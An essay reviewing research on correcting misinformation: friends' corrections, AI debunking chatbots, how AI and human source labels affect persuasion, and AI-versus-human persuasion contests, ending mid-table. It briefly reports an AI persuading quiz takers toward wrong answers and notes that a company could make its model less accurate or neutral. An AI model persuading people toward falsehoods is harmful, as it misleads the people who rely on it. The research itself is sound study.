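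Corrections lowered belief in the false claims, and their quality made little difference. ThePrint reported that "I don't think that's true, bro" did about as well as a correction backed by professional fact-checking. This doesn't fit well with the view that corrections work mainly by supplying evidence. Any reply may show onlookers that the claim is disputed, and that may have been enough to make people hesitate over a rumor they had no strong attachment to. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

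Participants in the study knew nothing about the person making the correction, so it isn't evidence that corrections from friends are effective, though it is sometimes cited as such. They were also watching somebody else get corrected. *A Relationship-Centered and Culturally Informed Approach to Studying Misinformation on COVID-19* points out that most research on social media has this design, whereas corrections in private messages usually pass between people who know each other. Unlike the person who posted the rumor, an onlooker can change their mind without admitting anything to anyone.

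A later experiment found much smaller effects. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Beneath four of the six false posts, some participants saw a short corrective comment from another user, and others saw a similar comment with a link to a news organization's fact-check. In India, comments with a link lowered the perceived accuracy of the false claims by 0.16 on a four-point scale, or about 11%. Comments without a link lowered it by 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Neither kind had a significant effect on belief in Brazil or the United Kingdom, though British participants believed so little of the misinformation beforehand that there was hardly anything to correct.

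Across the three countries, adding the link made no significant difference, which fits the earlier Indian result. But participants couldn't click the links, and the comments were only about a sentence long. The experiments therefore show that a small amount of evidence adds little to a brief objection, but not what would happen if a peer spent half an hour going through somebody's reasons.

It is also unclear whether corrections from peers work better or worse than those from experts. Altay and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which corrections from experts were more effective than those from other people, but that analysis compared results across different studies. In a single experiment that varied only the corrector, the World Health Organization and anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. None of these experiments compared corrections of the same beliefs by a friend, a relative,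 an expert and a chatbot, and their outcomes range from private ratings to public replies, so their results can't be used to rank the correctors.

### Why the people closest to a believer hold back

People often don't use their influence over friends to correct them. *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2023) analyzed conversations from public and private WhatsApp groups and found that members seldom corrected one another. When they did, they usually made a polite request, according to the 2025 journal version.

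Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall (2022), in *Covid Vaccines and Online Personal Messaging*, interviewed 102 people in Britain about what they did when someone they knew shared a falsehood. Many habitually avoided conflict. One mother recalled an anti-vaccine post in a WhatsApp group for school parents. Nobody replied to it, and then someone changed the subject. She called this cowardly, but she didn't want to challenge the post in front of 30 other mothers. Because she stayed silent, any other parent who disagreed with the post would have seen nobody object to it.

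Closeness affects both whether and how people object to false claims. The older adults interviewed for *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation* would post a counterargument to a stranger, but with friends and relatives they preferred to send a private message, suggest another source of information, or avoid the subject. Many respondents in a Malaysian study, *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*, ignored false claims because they wanted to avoid conflict or thought correction was futile. Some made an exception when a loved one was affected or when they were close to the person posting. Closeness can therefore encourage correction as well as discourage it, and the interviews don't show which is more common.

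Because of this reluctance, the 73% acceptance rate on Twitter may describe the easier cases. If people correct a friend only when they expect the friend to take it well, the data leave out the friendships in which correction would go badly.

Those who do speak up risk the relationship. One of Chadwick and colleagues' interviewees had a friend who believed that COVID vaccines contained microchips, and told him he had lost his mind. The friend said he had to go and ended the conversation. They remained close and still chatted often, but never about vaccines, so the interviewee had no further chance to correct the belief.

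Friends may have influence on Twitter because people hate to look foolish in front of them, and this could also explain why the partners of conspiracy believers found confrontation so damaging. If people fear looking foolish, some will concede quickly, while others will defend themselves or leave. A believer who concedes to a spouse must also live with having lost the argument, and may expect to hear about it again. This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture, because it rests on interviews and none of these studies varied how much was at stake in the relationship while keeping the wording of the correction the same.

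Corrections from strangers have social drawbacks too. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) cites a field experiment which found that people shared more partisan and more toxic material after being publicly corrected on Twitter. A private word from a friend might avoid that reaction, as many of the older adults seemed to assume, but the experiment did not compare public corrections with private ones.

Some of Chadwick and colleagues' interviewees kept quiet in larger groups partly because they weren't sure of their facts about vaccine safety. This shows that they lacked confidence, but it doesn't show that their corrections would have failed. The Indian experiment suggests that they needed few facts, since doubt expressed without evidence worked as well as doubt backed by evidence.

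But a committed believer, unlike someone glancing at a rumor in a group chat, can ask what brought down a particular building or why a document has a gap in it, and "I don't think that's true" doesn't answer the question. If a relative has to look up the answer that evening, the conversation has usually moved on by the time they find it. Friends and family may even share the belief, although AI debunking still works when they do. Lack of knowledge plausibly explains why many relatives' corrections fail, but this has not been tested in the studies of friends and peers. A direct test would give some relatives the facts a chatbot uses, give others no preparation, and compare how much each group changed believers' minds.

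## Removing one ingredient at a time from AI debunking dialogues

A chatbot can look up an answer quickly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, thought this might matter a great deal, because a standard rebuttal may never address the evidence a particular person finds convincing.

The researchers tested the idea in 2024 on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. For the treatment group, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each participant's belief rating and reasons for believing the theory, and instructed it to talk the participant out of it over three rounds of messages. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief in the treatment group fell by about 20%. It fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted with the model about an unrelated topic in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second.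 The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment two months later. A professional fact-checker they hired checked 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 (99.2%) true and one misleading.

These experiments couldn't show why the conversations worked. The model gave evidence, but it was also courteous and patient and wrote very long replies, and any of these might have been the reason.

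### Jet fuel and steel

Many people who think the September 11 attacks were an inside job argue that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, so explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center. Rand explained the reply to this argument in an interview with The Wall Street Journal.

The argument starts from two facts: steel melts at about 1,370°C, and a jet fuel fire does not get that hot. Believers seldom state its third premise, that the steel had to melt before the towers could fall, and that premise is false. VERIFY, a television fact-checking service, quotes the engineer Brian Kross as saying that steel can soften at 538°C. Rand said that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100°F (roughly 590°C), and a beam that weak may no longer hold up the floors above it. The fires were hot enough to weaken steel this much, and they burned for about an hour in the South Tower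 and nearly two in the North.

This reply concedes both of the believer's facts and still explains the collapse, much as the signs of arson gave readers of the warehouse story another cause for the fire. The argument that so large a plot would have leaked is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the towers fell without melted steel.

A person can accept the reply completely and go on believing in the plot, and Bayes' theorem shows why this need not be stubbornness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman would put the odds of an inside job at 1 to 4 before considering any evidence. The jet fuel argument multiplies those odds by 2.3, and her other reasons together multiply them by 7:

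1/4 × 2.3 × 7 ≈ 4, or a belief of 80%

If the reply disposes of the jet fuel argument altogether, its factor drops to 1:

1/4 × 1 × 7 = 1.75, or a belief of 64%

That is close to the average change in the chatbot experiments. To bring her below 50%, the model would also have to weaken her other reasons until they multiplied the odds by less than 4.

### Eight versions of one conversation

In *Just the Facts*, published in November 2026, Costello and colleagues varied features of the conversation in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. As before, participants rated an AI's one-sentence summary of their belief, talked with the AI and rated the summary again. In the first experiment, 1,290 believers each got one of eight versions of this procedure. One version repeated the 2024 treatment using GPT-4, and each of the others changed a single feature to test whether the effect depended on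 it.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall (points) | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argues with evidence | 333 | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| No Facts | The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI informs, with no instruction to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | 19.5% |
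| Overt | Participants learn that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate the belief before elaborating on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 20.3% |

The last column shows how many people who started above 50 finished below it. Only the No Facts version differed reliably from the baseline.

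The No Facts prompt forbade counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but required the AI to make clear that it considered the theory false. The model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it encouraged participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. It made fewer than one specific, checkable claim per conversation, compared with 12.5 in the baseline version. But the two versions scored the same on building rapport and finding common ground when another model, GPT-4o, rated their opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies.

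A friendly chatbot that disagreed without giving reasons reduced belief by about a third as much as the baseline condition did. Even that may overstate its effect, because in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that received no debunking.

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt took away several things at once, including facts, citations and precision. It also led the AI to tell far more stories and appeal to empathy more often. An invitation to think of the victims could easily annoy someone who believes the government murdered them. One of the researchers' analyses linked appeals to empathy to slightly smaller falls in belief, though another found no connection. The stories and appeals that replaced the evidence may therefore account for some of the gap between the two versions.

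The Just-the-Facts and Concise versions make that less worrying, because they changed the style but kept the evidence. The Just-the-Facts prompt asked the model to describe the evidence and explain which claims were true or false. The Concise prompt cut the AI's side from 1,226 words to 588 and its factual claims from about 26 to 18. In both versions, the model scored more than a standard deviation lower on rapport because it dropped the pleasantries, but belief fell at least as much as in the baseline version.

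The baseline prompt tells the model to argue against whatever theory the participant names, even a true one. In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants named a real plot, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The conversations did not significantly lower belief in those plots, but there were too few cases for a useful estimate. The Just-the-Facts prompt, which asks for an accurate account of the evidence, seems safer, and this experiment found no sign that it is less persuasive.

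The Overt and Adversarial versions added only a sentence or two to the participants' instructions, and the AI itself still followed the baseline prompt. Participants in the Overt version read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue. Those in the Adversarial version read that they and the AI would debate the belief, each trying to persuade the other. Both sets of instructions still ended by describing the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". These versions show that people can change their minds when they know the AI's aim or expect an argument, but not how people respond to a chatbot that is openly partisan or argues to win.

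Tone may matter if it is bad enough. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about experiments, not yet written up, that compared affirming, neutral and condescending chatbots. The affirming and neutral chatbots did equally well, but the condescending one was somewhat less effective with people who knew it was an AI.

The researchers used the last two versions in the table to check whether the fall in belief came from how they measured it. If the AI's summary read "the government destroyed the towers, because jet fuel can't melt steel", a participant could give up the point about steel and lower the rating, but still think the government did it. Leaving such evidence out of the summary made no difference. Writing at length about their evidence might also have shifted people's first rating by making them reflect on the belief, but it didn't matter whether they gave that rating before or after writing.

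Two further analyses favor evidence, although more weakly. Across the versions that changed what the AI wrote, belief fell by about 4.9 points more for each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal in the opening message, and by 3.2 for each additional standard deviation of citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no detectable association with the fall. But the researchers did not randomly assign these strategies, and a model may find more facts to use against a theory that is easier to refute. When asked what had persuaded them, participants who lowered their ratings mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and crediting good evidence is more flattering than crediting the AI's friendliness.

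### One message in place of a conversation

The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested the effect of the back-and-forth. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the group that had the usual three rounds of conversation. It fell by 11.8 points in a second group, who read a single message answering the reasons they had given and could not reply, and by 1.4 points in the control group.

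After subtracting the control group's fall, the effect was 13.2 points for the conversation and 10.4 for the message. The message's effect was therefore about 79% as large, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The researchers estimate a 97% probability that the conversation worked better, but only a 7% probability that it was better by more than five points.

This is evidence against the idea that people change their minds mainly because a chatbot patiently answers each objection. Even the full dialogue's small advantage might come from its additional facts rather than the exchange, since it contained about 44 factual claims and the single message contained 19. However, the single message was still tailored to each participant, because the model wrote it in reply to the theory and evidence that the participant had already written out.

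More people dropped out of the conversation (5.1%) than out of the single-message group (0.8%), which could have made the conversation look more effective if people who weren't persuaded left early. When the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, the effects were still 12.5 and 10.3 points.

### Who changed their minds

The researchers also looked for participant characteristics that made the full conversation more or less effective. The table gives the estimated fall in belief, beyond that in a control group, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each characteristic.

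| Characteristic | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| Friends and family share the belief | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Importance of the belief | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Found earlier counterarguments weak | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Open-minded thinking | 12.3 | 19.8 |

The trust result is the most secure because it combines data from the second experiment and the two from 2024, a total of 2,594 people. Before the conversation, participants rated how much they generally trusted new AI technologies like ChatGPT. Those with little trust still changed their beliefs considerably, so trust isn't necessary. Costello and colleagues measured trust but never varied it, and they call its contribution modest, though a gap of almost seven points is larger than "modest" might suggest.

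That gap is nearly half the average effect. But people who trust AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the comparison can't show that trust itself caused the larger change.

The conversation also weakened beliefs that friends and family shared. Participants rated how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the quarter who answered 80 or higher, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control chat, roughly half the effect in the whole sample. The single message lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Across the full scale, the single message was significantly less effective on more widely shared beliefs, but the conversation was not. This suggests that the back-and-forth may help most when a believer's friends agree with the theory, but the difference between the two formats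 was not significant.

People who considered the theory important to their worldview changed less too. The trend was not significant in this experiment, but it was significant in the larger of the two 2024 experiments. The result for open-minded thinking comes from the other 2024 experiment, which measured it about 12 days after the conversation. Changing their minds may therefore have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded.

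People who remembered earlier counterarguments as weak changed their beliefs less. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation that people keep their beliefs because they have heard only poor objections. If that were so, this group should have changed the most when they heard good ones. They may find every objection weak, or their theories may be harder to refute. The result also disappears when the analysis is corrected for the number of characteristics tested, so it may be chance.

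### How much the experiments can rule out

Each comparison with the baseline version could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the 10.9-point fall. For example, the Overt version, which told people the AI's aim, had an estimated effect 1.8 points smaller than the baseline's, but its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. Disclosing the aim might therefore reduce the effect by about half or not at all.

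Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each version with facts kept at least half of the baseline effect. The probability that the Overt version kept three-quarters is only 68%. It is therefore fair to say that disclosure isn't necessary for a large effect, but saying that it makes no difference would overstate the evidence.

Removing features one at a time can also miss the effect of features that substitute for each other, because either one can be enough on its own. For example, people might tolerate a curt chatbot because they think it is neutral, and a chatbot with an agenda because it is polite. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test combinations.

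The participants were paid volunteers from an online survey panel, and about 56% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and older. They did not know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, so the study did not attract only people eager to discuss the subject. But on average, they rated their theory as slightly less than "moderately important" to their view of the world. Someone who spends every weekend with fellow believers might react differently or never agree to talk to the chatbot.

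Most participants also still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment of the 2024 study, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, although the Wall Street Journal introduced its interview by reporting that most people in the study had changed their minds. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of those who had started above the midpoint crossed it after the full conversation. Of the 1,058 participants in the first experiment who explained their reaction to an AI that used facts, 474 (45%) had left their rating unchanged or raised it.

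### Objections from the transcripts

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analyzed the published transcripts from the 2024 study, with the original researchers' support, and looked closely at people who resisted. One participant wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and another was tired of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Others treated the chatbot as a gullible person who believed whatever officials wrote.

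Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments treat the chatbot as the same thing for everyone, when one user may see an expert and another a corporate script. Effects that researchers attribute to arguments might therefore depend on what people think of the chatbot. The trust results support part of this. But the researchers assigned people to versions at random, so differences in participants' prior views of AI are unlikely to explain why the No Facts version did so much worse. Those differences could better explain why the same approach persuades one person and infuriates another. The single trust question can't capture them because it doesn't separate doubts about a chatbot's knowledge from doubts about its honesty.

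Their second concern is that angry participants may have left more convinced. The transcripts show that participants were angry, but not whether the conversation strengthened their belief. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined people who used DebunkBot, the public version of the chatbot that the researchers had put online. About 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. Some users were probably joking, and the visitors were unusually educated and mostly Democrats. Ratings also drift up and down by themselves, so without a control group we can't use the 17% to estimate how often debunking backfires. A better test would compare the share of people whose ratings rose in the treatment and control groups of the original experiments.

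The third objection is that researchers should test several prompts and models before attributing the results to AI in general. Wardle and colleagues point out that one paragraph of instructions produced about 1.4 million words of conversation, and that the model often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counseling method, without being told to. *Just the Facts*, which appeared about four months after their article and does not discuss it, does part of this testing. It prints and compares several prompts and reports similar effects with two generations of OpenAI's models, but its main analyses include no other company's models. Results from the Concise and Just-the-Facts versions also suggest that the counseling style was unnecessary.

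Dollman tried the chatbot with the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory and found it patronizing and too ready to debate on the believer's terms. Its most convincing reply came only after he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence. This is one user's experience, but it points to a gap in the experiments. Every version with facts responded to the participant's own reasons, and none opened with the strongest general case against the theory. The experiments therefore show that evidence matters, but not how much tailoring it to the person matters.

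### Whether a well-prepared person could do the same

Rand, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT Sloan that debunking may be difficult because people struggle to "marshal just the right set of facts". On this view, friends and relatives fail because they don't have specific evidence at hand, and they would do about as well as the AI if they did.

The single-message result makes this more plausible. If one written reply keeps most of the effect, a relative who has no answer at dinner could check the facts and send a careful message the next day, without needing to match a chatbot's speed. Rand advises practicing on DebunkBot beforehand or, better still, handing the believer a phone and letting the chatbot find the evidence.

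But no human debunker took part in either *Just the Facts* experiment. In a related experiment, the same three researchers and two colleagues told some participants they were talking to a human expert, but an AI wrote those replies too. When partners of conspiracy believers began by laying out the facts, they had little success, and nobody knows whether better facts would have helped them.

The researchers also never removed the advantage of privacy. In every version, participants typed their answers in confidence to a machine they would probably never deal with again, so they could give up a belief without a spouse or friend finding out. The researchers told participants in the Adversarial version to expect a debate, but losing it would have had no social consequences.

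## The same correction under an AI label and a human label

An experimenter can find out whether it matters that a corrector is a machine by keeping the words the same and changing only the source label, which is what participants are told about who is speaking. This tests the idea that people defer to a chatbot because they think it is impartial.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports this test with 955 people. Of these, 506 had described a conspiracy theory they believed. The other 449 had not, so the researchers asked them for a belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Participants then had the usual debunking conversation with GPT-4o, this time for two rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". They also varied the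 prompt so that the model chatted like a person in some conversations.

Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points (11.8%) and belief in the other claims by 5 points (6.0%). Neither the label, the style, nor any combination of the two made a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.25).

A study can also find no significant difference because it is too small, so the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. A model without label and style predicted the data about 518,000 times better than one that included them. The evidence about the label alone is weaker, because that figure covers all six terms added in the larger model, for the label, the style, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If the six contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 9, since 9 to the sixth power is roughly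 530,000. A factor of 9 is respectable evidence against a large effect of the label, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

Participants seem to have noticed the label, because those who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary. But the instructions never said the expert was human, and not everyone assumed it. In their closing comments, 45% of the expert group described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the participants who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out under the expert label (47.5%) than under the AI label (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed nobody who left had changed their mind.

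Boissin and colleagues conclude that a human expert who could assemble the same facts and present them as calmly would do equally well. The experiment supports only part of this, because GPT-4o wrote the replies under both labels and no human had to match their facts, patience or length. The conclusion is also about experts, and it can be harder to concede a point to a friend or relative.

The two labels may also have worked equally well because people trusted them equally. An AI and an expert can both seem well informed and fairly impartial, so swapping one for the other would change little even if people care a lot about who is speaking. In an interview with the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 2025), Boissin said that the result did not mean source effects never matter, and that her team planned to test an AI that participants had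 reason to distrust.

### Experiments in which a human label worked better

Natasha Goel and colleagues compared other labels and got different results. For *Artificial Influence?*, they recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. The treatment groups talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds, believing their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey taker who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their belief under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate version. Compared with the survey taker label, the expert label worked better, but the ChatGPT label did not work significantly better.

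This doesn't establish that an expert beats ChatGPT, since ChatGPT's effect could lie between the other two. But the ChatGPT label had no detectable advantage over an anonymous stranger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots succeed because people find them uniquely credible. People who thought AI was especially objective or knowledgeable were not more affected by the ChatGPT label either. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) concludes that these results give little support for using AI to get around public distrust of human messengers.

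Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found the clearest advantage for a human label in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, although they had predicted the opposite. They expected people to argue back less against a machine, worry less about losing face in front of it, and assume it was neutral. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a COVID conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some participants knew their partner was an AI. Others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers used backstories and artificial delays to support this deception. Under both labels, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply to sound more human.

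In the final sample of 554 people, belief fell by about 7 points under the AI label and 13 under the human label. It rose by about 1 point in a control group that chatted about the fire department. The difference between the labels was 5.9 points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 9.2. More people also crossed the midpoint under the human label (18% against 12%), but that difference was not significant.

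It made no difference which of the three people participants thought they were debating. A trainee social worker has no special authority on vaccines, so superior expertise is unlikely to explain the label's effect. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which fits the retraction studies in which trustworthiness mattered more than knowledge. Statistically, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for much of the effect. But participants gave the ratings after the debate, and someone who has just changed their mind may well see the person who persuaded them as fair.

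Ballot and colleagues also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group. There was no matching group to remove under the AI label, so if the doubters were unusually hard to persuade, leaving them out would exaggerate the benefit of the human label. The doubters resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, though not in gender. By a rough calculation, if they had been included and had reacted like people who knew they were talking to an AI, the human-label group's average fall would have been about 11 points instead of 13. If none of them had changed their minds, it would have been just under 9. That is still more than the 7 points under the AI label, but the gap would be small enough to be chance.

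Ballot and colleagues suggest that the label mattered in their study, but not in Boissin and colleagues' study, because people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake and because the public had grown warier of chatbots by the time they ran their experiment. They tested neither idea, and the two experiments also used different models and different human labels. Tone may also explain the difference, since the rewriting made Claude's replies less polite and less eager to avoid conflict, and people may accept bluntness more readily from a journalist than from software. Ballot and colleagues doubt this because a human-like style made no difference under either label in the earlier study, but some unpublished experiments point toward it.

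### A condescending chatbot and a condescending expert

In the experiments David Rand described to The Wall Street Journal in May 2026, condescension weakened debunking only when people knew the speaker was an AI. When they believed they were talking to an expert, the condescending version worked as well as the others, but it made them less interested in talking to the expert.

No paper on these experiments seems to have appeared since. Rand gave no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the loss was or how certain the difference between the labels is.

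If the pattern holds, a label's average effect can hide effects that appear only under certain conditions. A study with only courteous replies might find that AI and human labels do equally well, while one with brusque replies might find that the human label does better. One possible reason is that people expect some arrogance from experts and discount it, but expect a machine to be neutral and take a sneer as a sign that somebody built it with an agenda. Rand did not offer this explanation, and nobody has tested it.

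The finding about willingness to talk may matter more outside the laboratory. Experimenters pay participants to finish a conversation, so they can measure how a condescending expert's facts affect someone who stays to hear them. In an ordinary conversation, such as one with a cousin at a barbecue, the listener can walk away. A rude correction from a person could therefore fail despite good arguments because the listener leaves before hearing them, and an experiment that measures only changes in belief among people who finish would miss that failure.

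### Warnings about bias

Attaching a human name to an AI's words changes many things at once, including how much people think the speaker knows and whether they feel judged. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a narrower change. All 2,144 of their American participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, but some first read that it was biased against their political party.

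Each participant held at least one belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to persuade them of the consensus view over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank waiting screen and another quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing political party. The fourth group read a stronger version of that warning, with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

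The researchers used only true statements, which could make the same company look hostile to either party. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help reelect President Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund.

Among people who read no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than with no warning (plausible range 16% to 40%). The stronger warning also cut the share of people with firm views who completely reversed them, from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who read it stayed engaged, writing and arguing more, but afterwards they trusted AI less and were less willing to repeat the exercise.

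This is better evidence that perceived neutrality matters than a correlation between trust and persuasion would be, because the researchers created the doubt themselves. It also puts a rough limit on how much perceived neutrality matters, since almost three-quarters of the effect survived even though the warning appeared immediately before the conversation.

Some distrust of a partisan adviser is reasonable, but these participants seem to have applied it too broadly. A biased source should be more convincing when it argues against its own side, as a Republican senator did in disputing the death panel rumor and a left-leaning chatbot does in criticizing rent control. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion even when DiGiuseppe and Robison took into account whether the misconception matched the participant's party. People apparently trusted the chatbot less because it was partisan, without considering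 which way the bias would push its answer. This comparison relies on smaller groups, so its result is less certain.

Such suspicion has some basis. Rand, who recommends AI for debunking, told The Wall Street Journal that a company could instruct its model not to be entirely accurate or neutral.

### Fact-checks from Grok, Perplexity and others

People now have opinions about particular chatbots and the companies behind them, so "AI" is no longer a single label. On the social network X, users can ask for a fact-check of a post by replying to it and tagging Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, or the chatbot from the AI search company Perplexity. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two chatbots between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans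 than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

The researchers then showed fact-checks from these chatbots to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks labeled as coming from Grok, but not to those labeled as coming from Perplexity.

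Grok and Perplexity are both AI systems, so the split can't come from an attitude toward machines in general. Grok's association with Musk is the obvious candidate, though other differences between the two brands could contribute. The usage data also suggest that people choose a fact-checker whose politics they like, which matters because the two chatbots often give different verdicts. When both rated the same post, their verdicts matched only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. A user who dislikes Grok's answer therefore has a fair chance of getting a different one from Perplexity.

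An AI label can also be an advantage with people who distrust the human alternative. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) recruited 1,450 Republicans and analyzed how 1,209 of them behaved in a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by President Trump, most of which were false. Some posts carried a fact-checking label attributed to an AI, to independent fact-checkers, or to Community Notes, a system in which ordinary users add context to misleading posts.

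Taken together, the labels reduced engagement (reactions, comments and reposts) with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a starting level of 57.5%. The AI label reduced engagement the most, and reliably more than the independent fact-checker label, which had no dependable effect. The Community Notes label also outperformed the fact-checker label in the main analysis, but not in all robustness checks.

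Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers, but the experiment did not establish the reason. The effects are also small, and they concern what people did with a post, not what they believed. Someone might avoid sharing a flagged post to escape embarrassment while still thinking it true. The experiment does show that the value of an AI label depends on which human source it is compared with. In Ballot and colleagues' study, an AI did worse than a student or a journalist with no known politics, while here it did better than fact-checkers, whose profession many Republicans consider hostile.

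An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Fact-checks by people improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 percentage points. Fact-checks by ChatGPT, labeled as such, brought no improvement.

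This result comes from a difference in content between the two kinds of fact-check, not from the label. ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 of them false, and was unsure about the other 13. Most of the benefit from the human fact-checks came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed. Its verdicts did influence people, since belief in a true headline fell by 13 points when ChatGPT mislabeled it as false. DeVerna and colleagues therefore recorded a weakness of one early model, and their experiment can't show how people would react to the same fact-check under an AI label and a human label.

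### AI against live human persuaders

An AI produced the words in all the conversations described so far, whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Researchers have to test real people against the AI to find out whether people can match it.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues set up such a contest around a ten-question quiz (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with a human who earned money by steering them toward a particular answer, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same task. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI.

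| Which answer the persuader promoted | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong one | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude did better than the humans when nobody had said which partner was the machine, so an AI label can't have produced its advantage. The advantage was larger when Claude argued for wrong answers, perhaps because nearly everyone followed advice toward the correct ones, which left little room to do better. AI's persuasiveness therefore does not depend on its being right. Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the humans did not.

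Quiz questions are very different from cherished beliefs, and the human persuaders had no special skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested more skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who go door to door for charities and campaigns.

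Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the same experiment, they made one version of the AI write messages about as long as a debater's and send them about as fast.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
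| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
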